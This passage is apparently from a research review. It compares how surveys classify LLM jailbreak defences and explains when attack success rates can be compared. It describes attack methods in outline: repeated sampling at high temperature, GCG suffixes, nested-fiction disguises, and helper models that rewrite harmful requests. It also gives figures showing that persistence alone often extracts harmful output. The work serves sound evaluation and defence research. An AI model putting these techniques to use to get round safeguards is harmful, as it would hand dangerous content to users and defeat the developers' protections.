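The five classes follow three different principles. Training, evaluation and deployment are defined by the period in a system's life, indirect mitigations by a shared assumption about failure, and defences against indirect prompt injection by the type of attack. A defence can therefore qualify for more than one class. Barcha Correia and colleagues note that most defences against direct attacks also apply to indirect ones, and that, in practice, "indirect mitigations" includes whatever fits in no other class.

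To check whether NIST's scheme covered the existing literature, the reviewers searched an index of peer-reviewed work and added the papers that NIST cites, which gave 250 works. Of these, 71 met their criteria, chiefly that the authors had built and tested a defence for text models. The reviewers then added 17 papers with strategies that the search had missed, for a total of 88. They could not place all of these in NIST's classes, so they added new ones, including input and output filtering, steering of the model's word choices, and "self-reflection". They also divided changes to the prompt into changes to characters, tokens and sentences.

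### Schemes based on what a defence does

Hong and colleagues start from a defence's aim. Detection flags a suspicious prompt, answer or internal state without changing it. Mitigation intervenes to make harm less likely. They divide detection by what the defence inspects and mitigation by what it changes:

| Aim | Where | Subclasses |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Input | Prompt analysis; intention detection |
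| Detection | Output | Semantic detection; probability analysis |
| Detection | Inner state | Hidden states; gradients |
| Mitigation | Input processing | Prompt modification; safety prompts |
| Mitigation | Model training | Fine-tuning; adversarial training |
| Mitigation | Model-side intervention | Direct modification of the model; self-refinement while answering |
| Mitigation | Output processing | Output filtering; self-evaluation |

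Hong and colleagues give a defence every label that applies to it, arguing that a single dominant label would hide combinations. For example, back-translation, which guesses the request from the model's answer and submits the guess as a new prompt, counts as both prompt modification and self-evaluation. They developed the labels by reading 272 papers on attacks, defences and tests, and revised the classes several times. They used a language model only to help with the preliminary grouping.

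Detection and mitigation are harder to separate in a working system, because a detector protects nobody until something acts on its result. Hong and colleagues' own output filter looks for forbidden words in an answer and replaces the answers it flags with a refusal, and they give it both a detection label and a mitigation label. Their input filter replaces words such as "bomb" with a redaction mark, yet it has only a detection label. Under the rule that every applicable label counts, it should also be labelled prompt modification. Allowing several labels avoids an arbitrary choice between them, but two careful readers can still assign different labels to the same defence.

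Wang, Ji and colleagues avoid a single tree of classes altogether. They describe each guardrail by six separate properties:

| Dimension | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Intervention stage | Before, during or after the model's processing |
| Technical paradigm | Fixed rules; a classifier or statistical measure; another language model |
| Safety granularity | Single tokens; a whole prompt or answer; a whole conversation |
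| Reactiveness | Static or dynamic |
| Applicability | Whether it works without access to the model's internals |
| Explainability | Whether people can see why it reached its verdict |

A perplexity filter, for example, acts before the model, uses a statistical measure and is static. SmoothLLM acts after the model and is dynamic. Wang, Ji and colleagues call it rule-based because it searches the answers for key phrases. Llama Guard is a language model and can act before or after the main model.

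If every guardrail had exactly one value for each property, 216 combinations would be possible (3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2), far more than the 45 guardrails in the paper's table. But the properties are not independent. Wang, Ji and colleagues observe that nearly all guardrails that act during the model's processing use classifiers or statistical measures, since hidden states and gradients are numbers, not text that a keyword rule could search.

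Separate properties still need consistent definitions. The paper's introduction explains "dynamic" as adaptive rather than predefined, but the paper later defines a dynamic guardrail as one that alters the input. SmoothLLM clearly alters the input, though it is much less clear that it is adaptive, because it applies the same kind of random change to every prompt.

### Four defences in five schemes

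The table shows how each scheme classifies four defences. RPO is the computer-optimised protective string that developers attach to every prompt. "Absent" means that the paper neither lists nor tests the method as an individual defence.

| Scheme | SmoothLLM | Llama Guard | Perplexity filter | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Inference-time | Absent as a defence; used as a judge | Inference-time | Absent |
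| Wang, Ji and colleagues | Post-processing | Pre-processing and post-processing | Pre-processing | Absent |
| Xu and colleagues | Post-filter | Pre-filter | Pre-filter | Absent |
| Luo and Han | Input modification | Output guard | Input guard | Input modification |
| Hong and colleagues | Prompt modification | Absent | Output filtering | Safety prompts |

SmoothLLM changes the prompt before it reaches the model, then takes a vote on the model's answers. Wang, Ji and colleagues say they classify it by the vote because the defence decides whether a request is safe only once it has the answers. Luo and Han classify it by the change to the prompt, which comes first and is what breaks the attack.

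Hong and colleagues could have labelled both parts of SmoothLLM, but they label it only as prompt modification. This is more puzzling given how they label JailGuard, which also creates variants of a prompt and compares the answers. They label JailGuard as probability analysis and output filtering, not prompt modification, so the two methods have no label in common. Wang, Ji and colleagues, by contrast, describe them side by side as post-processing defences that work on the same principle.

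Surveys classify Llama Guard differently partly because it can be installed to check either prompts or answers. Xu and colleagues list it as a filter on prompts. Luo and Han use a later version as an output guard that screens the request and the answer together. Wang, Ji and colleagues record both uses. All these labels are correct, but "Llama Guard" in a table of results could refer to a check on the prompt or on the answer, and a check on the answer has more information to use. Zhang and colleagues use a version of Llama Guard only to judge whether the other defences in their experiments have failed.

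Four schemes place the perplexity filter on either the input or the output side of the model. Three place it on the input side, and the fourth, by Hong and colleagues, places it on the output side because it classifies a different program with the same name. The filter from 2023 measures how unlikely the prompt is. The program Hong and colleagues tested generates five candidate answers and measures how predictable each one is to the target model. It returns the most predictable answer if that answer meets a threshold, and otherwise a refusal. Hong and colleagues say that their label describes this version and that the paper they cite screens prompts.

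Three of the five schemes leave out RPO. Wang, Ji and colleagues omit it because they cover only guardrails, which they distinguish from methods that rely on prompts or on training. Hong and colleagues define "guardrail" more broadly, as policies, system messages, filters and classifiers that constrain a model while it runs. That definition is wide enough to include a safety string like RPO's. The two schemes that include RPO both put it on the input side, and one has a narrower class for safety prompts.

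These four defences are too few to show how often surveys disagree, but they suggest that disagreement is likely when the developer's work, the defence's decision and its effect happen at different times. A filter that reads a prompt and blocks it does all its work at one moment, so surveys are unlikely to classify it differently.

Circuit Breakers are an extreme case, because developers train them into the model long before they disrupt a harmful answer. Xu and colleagues classify the method as fine-tuning. Hong and colleagues call it direct modification of the model, which they treat as separate from ordinary safety fine-tuning. Barcha Correia and colleagues discuss it alongside unlearning. Wang, Ji and colleagues class it as an intra-processing guardrail, because they focus on how it interrupts the model during writing. This is hard to reconcile with their own definition of a guardrail,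 which leaves the model's weights unchanged.

Surveys also disagree about back-translation. Luo and Han cite it as an example of output refinement, since it starts from a finished answer and may end by withholding it. Barcha Correia and colleagues class it as sentence-level input modification, since the model receives a reconstructed prompt. Hong and colleagues give it two labels, one for output refinement and one for input modification.

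### One label or several

Some of these differences come from how many labels a survey gives each method. Xu and colleagues say they grouped methods by their dominant mechanism, to keep the categories clear and reduce overlap. Of the 20 defences in their table, seven are fine-tuning methods and only one is a system prompt. Because each defence has one label, the classes are easy to count and their shares add up to 100%, which they would not if defences had several labels.

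Somebody has to decide which part of a defence dominates. For SmoothLLM, one could argue that it is the garbling, because without it the votes would all come from the same prompt, or that it is the vote, because without it the user would get the answer to a damaged prompt. No measurement settles the matter, and Xu and colleagues do not explain their choice for individual defences.

A survey that gives each defence a single label can still record its other properties. Alongside each defence's class, Xu and colleagues record whether it works without access to the model's weights, whether it transfers between models, whether it needs an additional language model or further training, and when it requires extra computation. They note that SmoothLLM needs no access to the weights and must run the model repeatedly. For a shop choosing a defence for its chatbot, those two facts are probably more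 useful than SmoothLLM's class, "post-filter".

This also makes the scheme of Xu and colleagues more like that of Wang, Ji and colleagues than it first appears. Both tables describe a method by several properties, but Xu and colleagues use one of them, the stage, to define their classes, while Wang, Ji and colleagues treat it as one of six.

### How many surveys there are, and why authors keep adding schemes

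Recent papers give only a rough idea of how many surveys exist. Hong and colleagues compare their work with 26 earlier papers, including 12 surveys and three "systematization of knowledge" papers. They mark 11 of the 12 surveys as classifying defences at least in part. Xu and colleagues list 28 earlier works, including seven surveys. Barcha Correia and colleagues found seven peer-reviewed reviews besides NIST's report. These lists serve different purposes and may overlap, so adding them together could count some surveys more than once. It is safe to assume that at least fifteen reviews exist, but not every review offers a separate scheme. Barcha Correia and colleagues credit none of their seven with a taxonomy, and say that none follows NIST's or any other established framework.

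The reviews also differ in what they count. Xu and colleagues describe 20 defences from every stage. Wang, Ji and colleagues describe 45 guardrails but leave out most methods based on training. Barcha Correia and colleagues count 88 studies of defences rather than individual defences.

Several researchers who propose new schemes have complained about the state of the field. Wang, Ji and colleagues call the landscape of guardrails fragmented and say it lacks a unified taxonomy, then propose one. The complaint is reasonable, because a general survey of defences may include little about how guardrails differ from one another. But a new taxonomy can unify the field only if other researchers adopt it.

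Xu and colleagues presented their paper at the same conference as Wang, Ji and colleagues, the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, so neither team could easily have built on the other's finished work. The two papers classify SmoothLLM the same way but disagree on Llama Guard and Circuit Breakers.

Incentives probably also contribute to the disagreement. A survey needs to offer reviewers something new, and a new taxonomy is an obvious choice. All three "systematization" papers discussed here, those by Xu, by Hong and by Wang, Ji and their colleagues, list a taxonomy as their first contribution. None of them gives this incentive as a motive, and each also has a substantive reason for its scheme. Hong and colleagues, for example, wanted to preserve combinations.

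A survey that borrows an earlier scheme may still classify individual defences differently. Luo and Han adapted two earlier schemes, one of them from Wang, Ji and colleagues, but moved SmoothLLM from post-processing to input modification and no longer listed Llama Guard among the input checks.

### Do the different classes harm comparison?

The main way they could do harm is by deciding what researchers test. Nobody can run every known defence, so a study often picks representatives of each class. Xu and colleagues say they chose theirs to cover all categories. They tested five defences:

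| Defence tested | Class in Xu and colleagues' scheme |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Pre-filter |
| Hidden State Guard | Pre-filter |
| SelfReminder | System prompt |
| Circuit Breakers | Fine-tuning |
| Aligner | Post-filter |

Two of the five defences are pre-filters and none is intra-process, although their own table lists four intra-process methods, including SafeDecoding. However, Wang, Ji and colleagues class Circuit Breakers, one of the five, as intra-processing, so by their classification the selection does include a defence that acts while the model generates text.

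Labels also affect what people conclude from the results. Xu and colleagues conclude that pre-filters give the most reliable protection, particularly those that use the model's internal states, and that methods which rewrite answers are less consistent. They base this on only two pre-filters and one rewriting method, and the two pre-filters sometimes performed very differently. Hidden State Guard stopped 97% of the otherwise successful PAIR attack prompts on a small Llama model, while Llama Guard stopped none.

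Hidden State Guard reads hidden states, and Wang, Ji and colleagues class detectors of that kind as intra-processing. If Hidden State Guard were moved to that class, Llama Guard would be the only pre-filter left, and the same measurements would favour defences that act inside the model. The advice to "use a pre-filter" would then change without any new tests, although developers would still be advised to consider Hidden State Guard.

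In Luo and Han's study, a defence's class determines which other defences it is ranked against. They first measure how well each defence, or combination of defences, preserves the quality of ordinary answers. Within each stage, they group these options by the number of defences involved and keep the four best in each group for testing against attacks. SmoothLLM is therefore ranked against safety reminders and RPO, which leave the user's words intact. If they had classed it as an output guard, it would have been ranked against Llama Guard and similar models. The same score could be enough to keep a defence in one class but not in another. The rule is sensible for their purpose, finding good options at each stage, but someone who reads only the final recommendations might think a missing defence was left out because it was insecure.

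The same metric can mean different things for different classes of defence. Wang, Ji and colleagues report how often jailbreak attempts get past a guardrail. For guardrails that act before or during the model's processing, this is the share of harmful requests that the guardrail mistakes for harmless. For those that act afterwards, it is the share of cases in which the guardrail misses harmful content in the answer.

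In an invented example, an unprotected model answers 40 of 100 attack prompts harmfully and refuses the other 60. An input guard lets 50 of the prompts through, and 12 of those produce harmful answers. An output guard misses 12 of the 40 harmful answers. The attack success rate (ASR) is 12% in both cases. But the input guard's pass rate is 50%, because it includes 38 prompts that the model refused anyway, while the output guard's is 12% of all attempts. The input guard therefore looks about four times worse, although it protects the user equally well. The ASR avoids this problem because it counts only the harmful answers that reach the user, whichever class the defence belongs to.

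Moving SmoothLLM from one class to another changes no measured result, and agreement on its class would not make two results comparable. Luo and Han, like Hong and colleagues, class SmoothLLM with defences that change the prompt, but their figures for it cannot be compared because they tested it differently. Luo and Han used 100 requests from one test set, scored the answers with a judge built for a different test set, and let attacks make repeated attempts. Hong and colleagues took their 100 requests from three test sets, relied mainly on a different judge, and tested different target models.

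People who have tried to compare defences also tend to blame the tests. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difficulties mainly to differences in experimental set-ups, such as test data and target models. Luo and Han point to varying settings and inconsistent definitions of attack success rate. Neither paper names incompatible taxonomies as the main obstacle.

Different schemes can also be useful for different jobs. A company that rents its model needs to know first which defences work without access to the weights. An engineer worried about slow replies needs to know when a defence runs and how often it calls a model. Wang, Ji and colleagues use their classes in this way, asking whether a defence's stage affects delay and whether its technical paradigm affects how much memory it needs, both of which can be tested. Luo and Han's classes help with combining several defences, and NIST's scheme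 is meant to provide a shared vocabulary. A single tree with one label per defence would probably serve most of these users badly.

This reply is persuasive about the size of the problem, but labels and test settings are not fully separate, because whether Llama Guard checks the prompt or the answer is itself a test setting. When a paper gives only the name of the defence, its class may be the only clue to which version the authors ran, and a reader who assumes another survey's class will misread the result. Users' different needs are also a better reason to record several properties of each defence than to give it several incompatible class names. A study could report what its version of a defence reads, what it changes and when it acts, and readers could then sort the results however they like.

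A common standard would help with vocabulary, but probably less than one might hope. Barcha Correia and colleagues tried to follow NIST's scheme and still had to interpret it. Strictly speaking, NIST treats unlearning as an indirect mitigation, but they moved it to training-time interventions. NIST also mentions model editing as a measure taken after initial training but doesn't define it, so they didn't include it as a class. They also found that one NIST diagram shows jailbreaking only as a direct attack aimed at misuse, while a later page also lists it as a form of indirect injection.

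## When can two attack success rates be compared?

Suppose one defence leaves an attack success rate (ASR) of 40% and another leaves 65%. Whether the first defence is safer depends on what each number estimates. Alexandra Chouldechova, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft work out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* when a difference between two ASRs supports the conclusion that one defence is safer. They use measurement theory, which social scientists use to check whether figures such as test scores or gross domestic product measure what people want to know.

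Chouldechova and colleagues compare the problem to a medical trial. If 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after two years, and 40% of patients on the standard drug are alive after three, we can't conclude that the new drug is better, because the periods differ. A larger trial would only measure the same two mismatched quantities more precisely. They found close equivalents of this mistake in well-known jailbreak papers, though medical researchers would be unlikely to make it.

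### The two conditions

The first condition is conceptual coherence: the quantities behind the two numbers must be ones that it makes sense to compare. The second is measurement validity: each ASR must be an accurate estimate of its quantity. To check either condition, researchers have to say what they are trying to measure, and Chouldechova and colleagues propose that they do so in three parts:

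- a success criterion, which defines what counts as harmful output
- a population of harmful requests, from which the test's requests are a sample
- the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's access, the number of attempts, and whether the attacker can adapt to the defence

In practice, a test uses a list of perhaps 100 requests to represent the population and a judge to represent the success criterion. The result is less valid if the list is unrepresentative or the judge makes mistakes. Judges also differ from one another. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six widely used judges and notes that they encode different definitions of success.

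An attack success rate (ASR) is useful only if it is based on a sensible definition of harm. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine defining harmful output as any answer that contains the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply that definition perfectly, but the resulting ASRs would have nothing to do with safety.

Hong and colleagues give a simpler rule, that the two configurations must match. But Chouldechova and colleagues argue that using the same procedure is neither enough nor always necessary. The same procedure can give an unfair comparison if, for example, a developer has trained the newer of two models on the test's prompts. And sometimes the procedures have to differ, since a fair test of toxic speech in Canada needs different materials in English and French. Still, anyone who uses different procedures has to show that they measure the same thing, and researchers studying defences rarely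 try to do so.

### Different rates with the same name

Researchers use "attack success rate" for several different calculations. Suppose a test has a set $D$ of requests and the attacker makes $N$ attempts at each. Let $I_{d,n}$ be 1 if the judge counts attempt $n$ at request $d$ as a success, and 0 otherwise. Luo and Han distinguish three versions. The first averages over all attempts:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{|D|\,N}\sum_{d}\sum_{n} I_{d,n}$$

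The second counts a request as jailbroken if any of the $N$ attempts at it succeeds:

$$\text{ASR}_{@N} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d}\max_{n} I_{d,n}$$

The third applies the same idea to $V$ variants of an attack, such as translations into different languages. One successful variant is enough:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{ens}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d}\max_{v} I_{d,v}$$

The average success rate per attempt can be far lower than the share of requests that succeed at least once in $N$ attempts. If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^N$. If $p$ is 2% for every request, the average is 2%, but about 64% of requests succeed at least once in 50 attempts. If $p$ is instead 4% for half the requests and zero for the rest, the average is still 2%, but about 44% of requests succeed at least once in 50 attempts, and more attempts can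 never raise that share above 50%.

| Chance of success per attempt | Average ASR | One success in 50 attempts | One success in 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% on every request | 2% | 64% | 98% |
| 4% on half the requests, 0% on the rest | 2% | 44% | 50% |

It follows that nobody can convert one kind of ASR into the other without knowing how the successes are spread over the requests. Luo and Han's results show how much the spread varies between real models. They sent 100 plainly worded harmful requests to several models, with no jailbreak, up to 80 times each:

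| Model | Average ASR | One success in 5 attempts | In 15 | In 36 | In 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 33% | 58% | 83% | 94% | 98% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32% | 46% | 56% | 63% | 67% |
| Llama 2 7B | 3% | 4% | 7% | 9% | 9% |

Vicuna and GPT-3.5 look equally safe on average, but a persistent user could get harmful output for almost every request from Vicuna and for only two-thirds of them from GPT-3.5. Llama 2's exact average attack success rate was 2.7%. If every request had that same chance of success on each attempt, 80 attempts would have worked at least once for about 89% of requests, but they did so for only 9%. Llama 2 must therefore have answered a few requests often and refused the rest almost every time.

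The choice between these rates can also decide whether a defence appears to work. One defence in Luo and Han's study puts ten examples of refusals before the user's prompt. Against one fixed jailbreak template on Vicuna, it cut the average ASR from 83% to 68%. But in the same answers, the attack still succeeded at least once in 15 attempts for all 100 requests, as it had without the defence.

Both calculations are valid. The average suits a service that suspends accounts after a few suspicious prompts, because the attacker gets few attempts. If attackers can open new accounts freely, or run the model on their own computers, the chance of at least one success matters more. But that chance depends heavily on the number of attempts, $N$. If a defence halves the chance of success per attempt from 2% to 1% on every request, the ASR over 50 attempts falls from 64% to 39%, which looks like a strong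 result. Over 500 attempts, the ASR is above 99% with or without the defence.

Counting variants of an attack raises a similar problem. If one jailbreak template works on 40 of 100 requests and a second works on a different 40, each has an ASR of 40%, but the pair has an ASR of 80% if success by either counts. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the literature uses the name "Top-1" for both calculations. The paper that introduced the GPTFuzzer attack uses it for the ASR of the best single template, while a large comparison of jailbreaks by Chu, Liu and colleagues uses it for success by any template.

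Attack papers also differ in whether they score an attack on the requests used to develop it. A prompt tuned by a program on 100 requests usually succeeds more often on those 100 than on new ones. The success rate on the original 100 applies to an attacker who prepares for each request, and the rate on new requests applies to someone who reuses a jailbreak found online.

### When extra attempts explain the result

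Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a comparison that Huang, Gupta and colleagues published in 2023. Their attack, Generation Exploitation, leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its next word. On Llama 2 13B, they reported an ASR of 89%, compared with 31% for GCG, the attack that adds a computed string to the request. They generated one answer per request for GCG but 392 for their own attack, eight at each of 49 settings, and a scoring model chose the most promising of the 392 for the judge.

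With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance of success per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success, so the comparison can't show that Generation Exploitation is the better attack. GCG ran 500 steps for each request, and each step produced a candidate string. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that trying 392 of those strings would have been a fairer test.

They also ran a version of the experiment themselves, with 100 requests and 49 answers per request at every setting. The settings included temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. The ASR for a single answer stayed around 20% at most settings, but the ASR rose with temperature when a request counted as a success if any of its 49 answers succeeded. Higher temperatures made success less likely for many requests, but gave a small chance of success to others that had almost none. These effects roughly cancelled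 out in the single-answer average, but over 49 attempts the small chances led to successes. On the smaller Llama 2 7B, the single-answer ASR rose more clearly with temperature, so the settings can matter even without repeated attempts.

Repeated attempts alone can raise the success rate a lot, so a jailbreak should have to beat plain requests, sent without a jailbreak, that are repeated as many times. Chu, Liu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods and gave each about 50 attempts per request, but they sent the plain requests only once. Llama 2 7B complied with 31% of the plain requests. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the model the same requests 50 times each at a very high temperature, they got at least one success for 83%. The best of the 17 methods had reached 88% on this model, and most had stayed below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the small gap between 83%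 and 88% means little, but the earlier comparison clearly overstated how much the jailbreaks helped.

In Luo and Han's data on Vicuna, with 80 attempts, repeating the plain request succeeded for 98% of requests. The four attacks in which another language model writes the prompts succeeded for between 70% and 91%.

Nguyen and colleagues showed that the number and arrangement of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request had an ASR of 64%, and DeepInception, which hides the request in nested fiction, had 32%. The rewriting attack had run five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while DeepInception had produced a single answer. When the researchers cut the rewriting attack to one search and let DeepInception produce five answers, the ASRs were 16% for rewriting and 66% for DeepInception. The rewriting attack had both fewer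 starting points and fewer attempts, so the experiment doesn't show which reduction lowered its ASR more. Even with an equal number of answers, the rewriting attack would use the model more, because it also needs the model to reword requests and check for refusals.

Their advice is to give the plain requests the same number of attempts and the same settings as the attack, and to report the single-attempt figure as well. They did this kind of test on Llama 2 7B, so there are now three published figures for what happens when someone simply keeps asking that model:

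| Study | Requests | Attempts at each | Temperature | Judge | Requests with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chouldechova and colleagues | 160 from Chu, Liu and colleagues | 50 | 2.0 | Small trained classifier | 83% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 50 from AdvBench | 100 | 0.8 | Qwen3-30B with written criteria | 50% |
| Luo and Han | 100 from JailbreakBench | 80 | 1.0 | HarmBench classifier | 9% |

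The number of attempts doesn't explain these differences, since the study with the fewest attempts has the highest figure. The requests, temperatures and judges also differ, and nobody has varied them one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributes. Comparing a baseline from one of these studies with a defended result from another could therefore make the defence look much better or worse than it is.

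Readers often cannot tell which calculation a paper used. Chouldechova and colleagues report that definitions of ASR are frequently ambiguous and that the code released with papers often omits the calculation. Readers usually cannot convert the figures afterwards either, because that requires a record of every answer.

Luo and Han fix the total number of queries per request and count the request as jailbroken if any query succeeds. With a budget of 15, an attack with five variants gets three attempts per variant, and an attack with one variant gets 15. This makes comparisons within a group of similar attacks much fairer. But the budget ranges from 5 to 80 between groups, so it would be a mistake to compare, say, a template attack's 94% success rate after 5 queries with another attack's 91% after 80.

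### Defence gain and relative reduction

Two correct ASRs for a defence, one with it and one without, still leave a choice about how to combine them. If the ASR is $A_0$ without the defence and $A_1$ with it, the relative reduction $R$ is the defence gain divided by the starting ASR:

$$R = \frac{A_0 - A_1}{A_0}$$

Hong and colleagues use the gain, and Luo and Han use the relative reduction. Suppose one defence cuts the ASR from 50% to 25% and another cuts it from 10% to 5%. The relative reduction is 50% for both, but the gains are 25 points and 5 points. If the second defence cut the ASR to 4% instead, it would rank higher on relative reduction (60% against 50%) but lower on gain (6 points against 25).

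How far a defence can lower the attack success rate depends on how vulnerable the model was without it. If 10% of attacks succeeded before, the rate can fall by at most 10 percentage points, so researchers who test on a weaker model can report larger drops. The relative reduction, which is the share of previously successful attacks that the defence stops, doesn't have this limit. But applying that figure to another model assumes that the defence would stop the same share there. This is a strong assumption, because the prompts that fool a well-trained model may be subtler than those that fool a weak one, and a filter may be worse at spotting them.

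Relative reductions are also unstable when the starting ASR is low, and averaging them hides this. Luo and Han tested two combinations of guard models on GPT-5.4-mini, using five attacks on 200 requests each. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded on 148, 4, 10, 15 and 104 requests, 281 in total. The first combination reduced the total to 3 and the second to 44. Luo and Han calculate the relative reduction for each attack and then average the five figures, and these averages differ by only 1.9 percentage points, at 92.3% for the first combination and 90.4% for the second.

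The two combinations have nearly the same average reduction because every attack has equal weight. The first combination let through one of the four requests for which the weakest attack had worked, so its reduction for that attack was only 75%. The second let through 43 of the 104 requests for which a much stronger attack had worked. If we add up the successes across all attacks before calculating the reductions, they are 99% and 84%. Equal weights make sense for someone who wants protection against many kinds of attack, but changing the verdict on one request for the weakest attack then moves the average by five points.

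A developer choosing a defence for one model can avoid many of these problems by comparing the final attack success rates on that model. Gains and relative reductions are mainly useful for estimating how well a defence would work on other models, but they are least reliable for that purpose.

### The requests in the test

Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to about 7% of the plain harmful requests in Luo and Han's test and 41% in Hong and colleagues'. The judges and settings differed, but the choice of requests probably explains much of the gap. Hong and colleagues drew 300 requests from three test sets and tried them on 29 models without any attack. They kept the 50 that produced the most harmful output, to test whether defences could reduce it, and the 50 that produced the least, to test whether attacks could increase it. The average ASR in this trial was 89% for the first group and 46%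 for the second.

Choosing requests deliberately is a sensible way to make a test informative, and using the same requests throughout keeps comparisons within the study fair. But the resulting ASRs apply to that set, not to harmful requests in general. If a defence lowers the ASR by 20 points on the chosen requests, that is weak evidence of how much it would lower the ASR on an ordinary sample.

Duplicates distort a set in a different way. AdvBench, one of the oldest and most widely used sets, contains many near-identical requests. If 20 of 100 requests ask for bomb instructions in slightly different words, a filter that learns to recognise that one topic can lower the ASR by up to 20 points. The 20 results will also tend to rise and fall together, so the test provides less information than 100 independent requests would. Nguyen and colleagues used a subset of 50 AdvBench requests from which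 earlier researchers had removed the duplicates, but papers that use the full set still circulate.

Some test requests labelled harmful are harmless. The 160 requests by Chu, Liu and colleagues were supposed to break the usage policies of companies such as OpenAI, but they include one for tips on using adult dating apps and one about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests on political activities against OpenAI's policy and judged that answering would clearly break it in one case, arguably in seven, and clearly not in two. Many of these requests are only questions about whether the model can do something, such as create talking points for a speech. Chu, Liu and colleagues had presented an ASR above 80% in this category as a sign that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were failing to follow the policy.

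Luo and Han are more relaxed about doubtful requests. They treat every request on their list as one the model should reject, whether or not it is harmful, because they want to compare attacks and defences rather than find the exact boundary of harm. This works if the doubtful requests affect all the defences equally, but they may not. A crude filter that blocks everything about sex or politics gets credit for refusing the question about dating apps, while a more careful defence that allows it is marked as failing. A test of over-refusal would score both decisions the opposite way.

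Chouldechova and colleagues also warn against comparing ASRs between categories of harm. A model with an ASR of 60% for adult content and 20% for hate speech may be more vulnerable to requests for adult content, or the test's adult-content requests may be easier. They liken this to comparing marks from a beginner's exam in one subject with marks from a graduate exam in another. If both sets of requests came from real use of a deployed system, the difference would at least reflect how often each kind of harm occurs in practice.

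### The model and its settings

The same model name can cover different systems. Meta originally recommended that developers run Llama 2 with a system prompt about safety, but later withdrew the recommendation. Luo and Han leave the prompt out, so their results for Llama 2 may not match those from a study that included it. Companies also update the models they host, so Hong and colleagues treat a result for a hosted model as a measurement of that model at a particular time. Luo and Han add that a provider may apply stricter filters to accounts that repeatedly break its rules. An experiment that sends thousands of harmful requests could trigger those filters halfway through, and defences tested later would then look better than those tested earlier.

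Sampling settings differ even between careful studies. Hong and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which makes a model's answers nearly repeatable, and stop each answer after 512 tokens. Luo and Han set it to 1 for attacks, so that repeated attempts give different answers, and allow 2,048 tokens or more. A temperature of 0 makes experiments easier to reproduce, but Nguyen and colleagues argue that it should not be the only test if real users get random variation. In their main experiment, Llama 2 gave no harmful answer to any of the 50 plain requests when asked once. They reached the 50% in the table above only by asking 100 times, at the default temperature of a popular program for running models.

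Even with all settings fixed, results can vary between runs. Hong and colleagues repeated one test of SmoothLLM, the defence that garbles copies of a prompt, three times on the same 100 requests. The defended ASR on Qwen3-8B was 60.7%, give or take 4.2 points. Many papers report a single run, so a difference of three or four points between the defences in them could easily be due to chance.

### The attacker's helper model

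Many attacks use a second language model to write or improve the jailbreak prompt. It is easy to overlook this helper because it belongs to neither the target nor the defence. Hong and colleagues tested its effect with ABJAttack, in which the helper turns a harmful request into a description of a character for the target to analyse. They kept the target, Qwen3-8B, the requests and the judge the same, and changed only the helper:

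| Helper model | ASR | Requests the helper refused to rewrite | ASR when it did not refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 61% | 0% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 44% | 12% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 14% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27% | 0% | 27% |

The best helper was Vicuna-13B, a 2023 model with little refusal training and far less general ability than GPT-5.2. It did better partly because it never refused to write the prompt, but it also did better on the requests that the other helpers accepted.

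Helpers with similar ASRs can succeed on different requests. The ASRs with GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 differ by only two points, but just 18 requests succeeded with both. An attacker who tried all four helpers would have succeeded on 88% of requests. A paper could therefore truthfully report an ASR of 27%, 61% or 88% for ABJAttack on this model, depending on which helpers it used. A defence tested against the weakest version could lower the ASR by at most 27 points.

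Researchers change helper models for good reasons, usually cost. Luo and Han ran several attacks with cheaper open models instead of the OpenAI models used in the original papers. Comparisons within their study are still fair, but "TAP" in their tables is not quite the same attack as "TAP" in the paper that introduced it.

### When a low rate means the model was confused

A model that can't understand a request disguised by a jailbreak will produce nothing dangerous, so its attack success rate (ASR) will be low. Ministral-8B, a small open model, is the clearest case in Hong and colleagues' study. It gave harmful output for 55.2% of the plain requests, but for an average of 24.8% when 16 attacks rewrote the same requests.

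Ministral's lower rate of harmful output under attack may reflect failed answers rather than greater safety. Hong and colleagues compared the model's output for each request with and without the attack. On average, an attack turned the output from safe to harmful for 8.7% of requests. For 38.9%, the model gave harmful output to the plain request but not to the rewritten one. In one case, it wrote a plan for a fraudulent charity when asked directly, but returned an empty answer when the request was hidden in a programming task. Qwen3-8B, given a request with a key word drawn in text characters, worked out the word but then failed to carry out the task.

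Not every such case is a failure of understanding. In another of their examples, the model Phi-4 continued a harmful request about drugs when asked plainly, then explicitly refused the disguised version. It may have treated the strange format as suspicious. Hong and colleagues don't report how many cases were confusion and how many were refusals, so the 38.9% is an upper limit on the effect of confusion.

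However, the pattern holds across models. Under the same 16 attacks, the six hosted models in the study, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, had an average ASR of 26.5%, and the five small open models had 36.8%. The attacks produced new harmful output at almost the same rate in both groups, 20.4% and 21.2%. But the open models were much more likely to produce harmful output for the plain request and not for the attack (20.3%, compared with 4.2% for the hosted models). Small models' ASRs under disguised attacks therefore reflect both weak refusal training, which raises the figure, and weak comprehension, which lowers it.

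This affects defences as well as models. A defence that garbles or paraphrases a prompt may lower the ASR because the target can no longer follow a complicated disguise, but a more capable target might still follow it. A test on a small model would then overstate the protection for a large one. Reporting the ASR for plain requests alongside the ASR under attack reveals the problem, and comparing each request's results with and without the attack shows how large it is.

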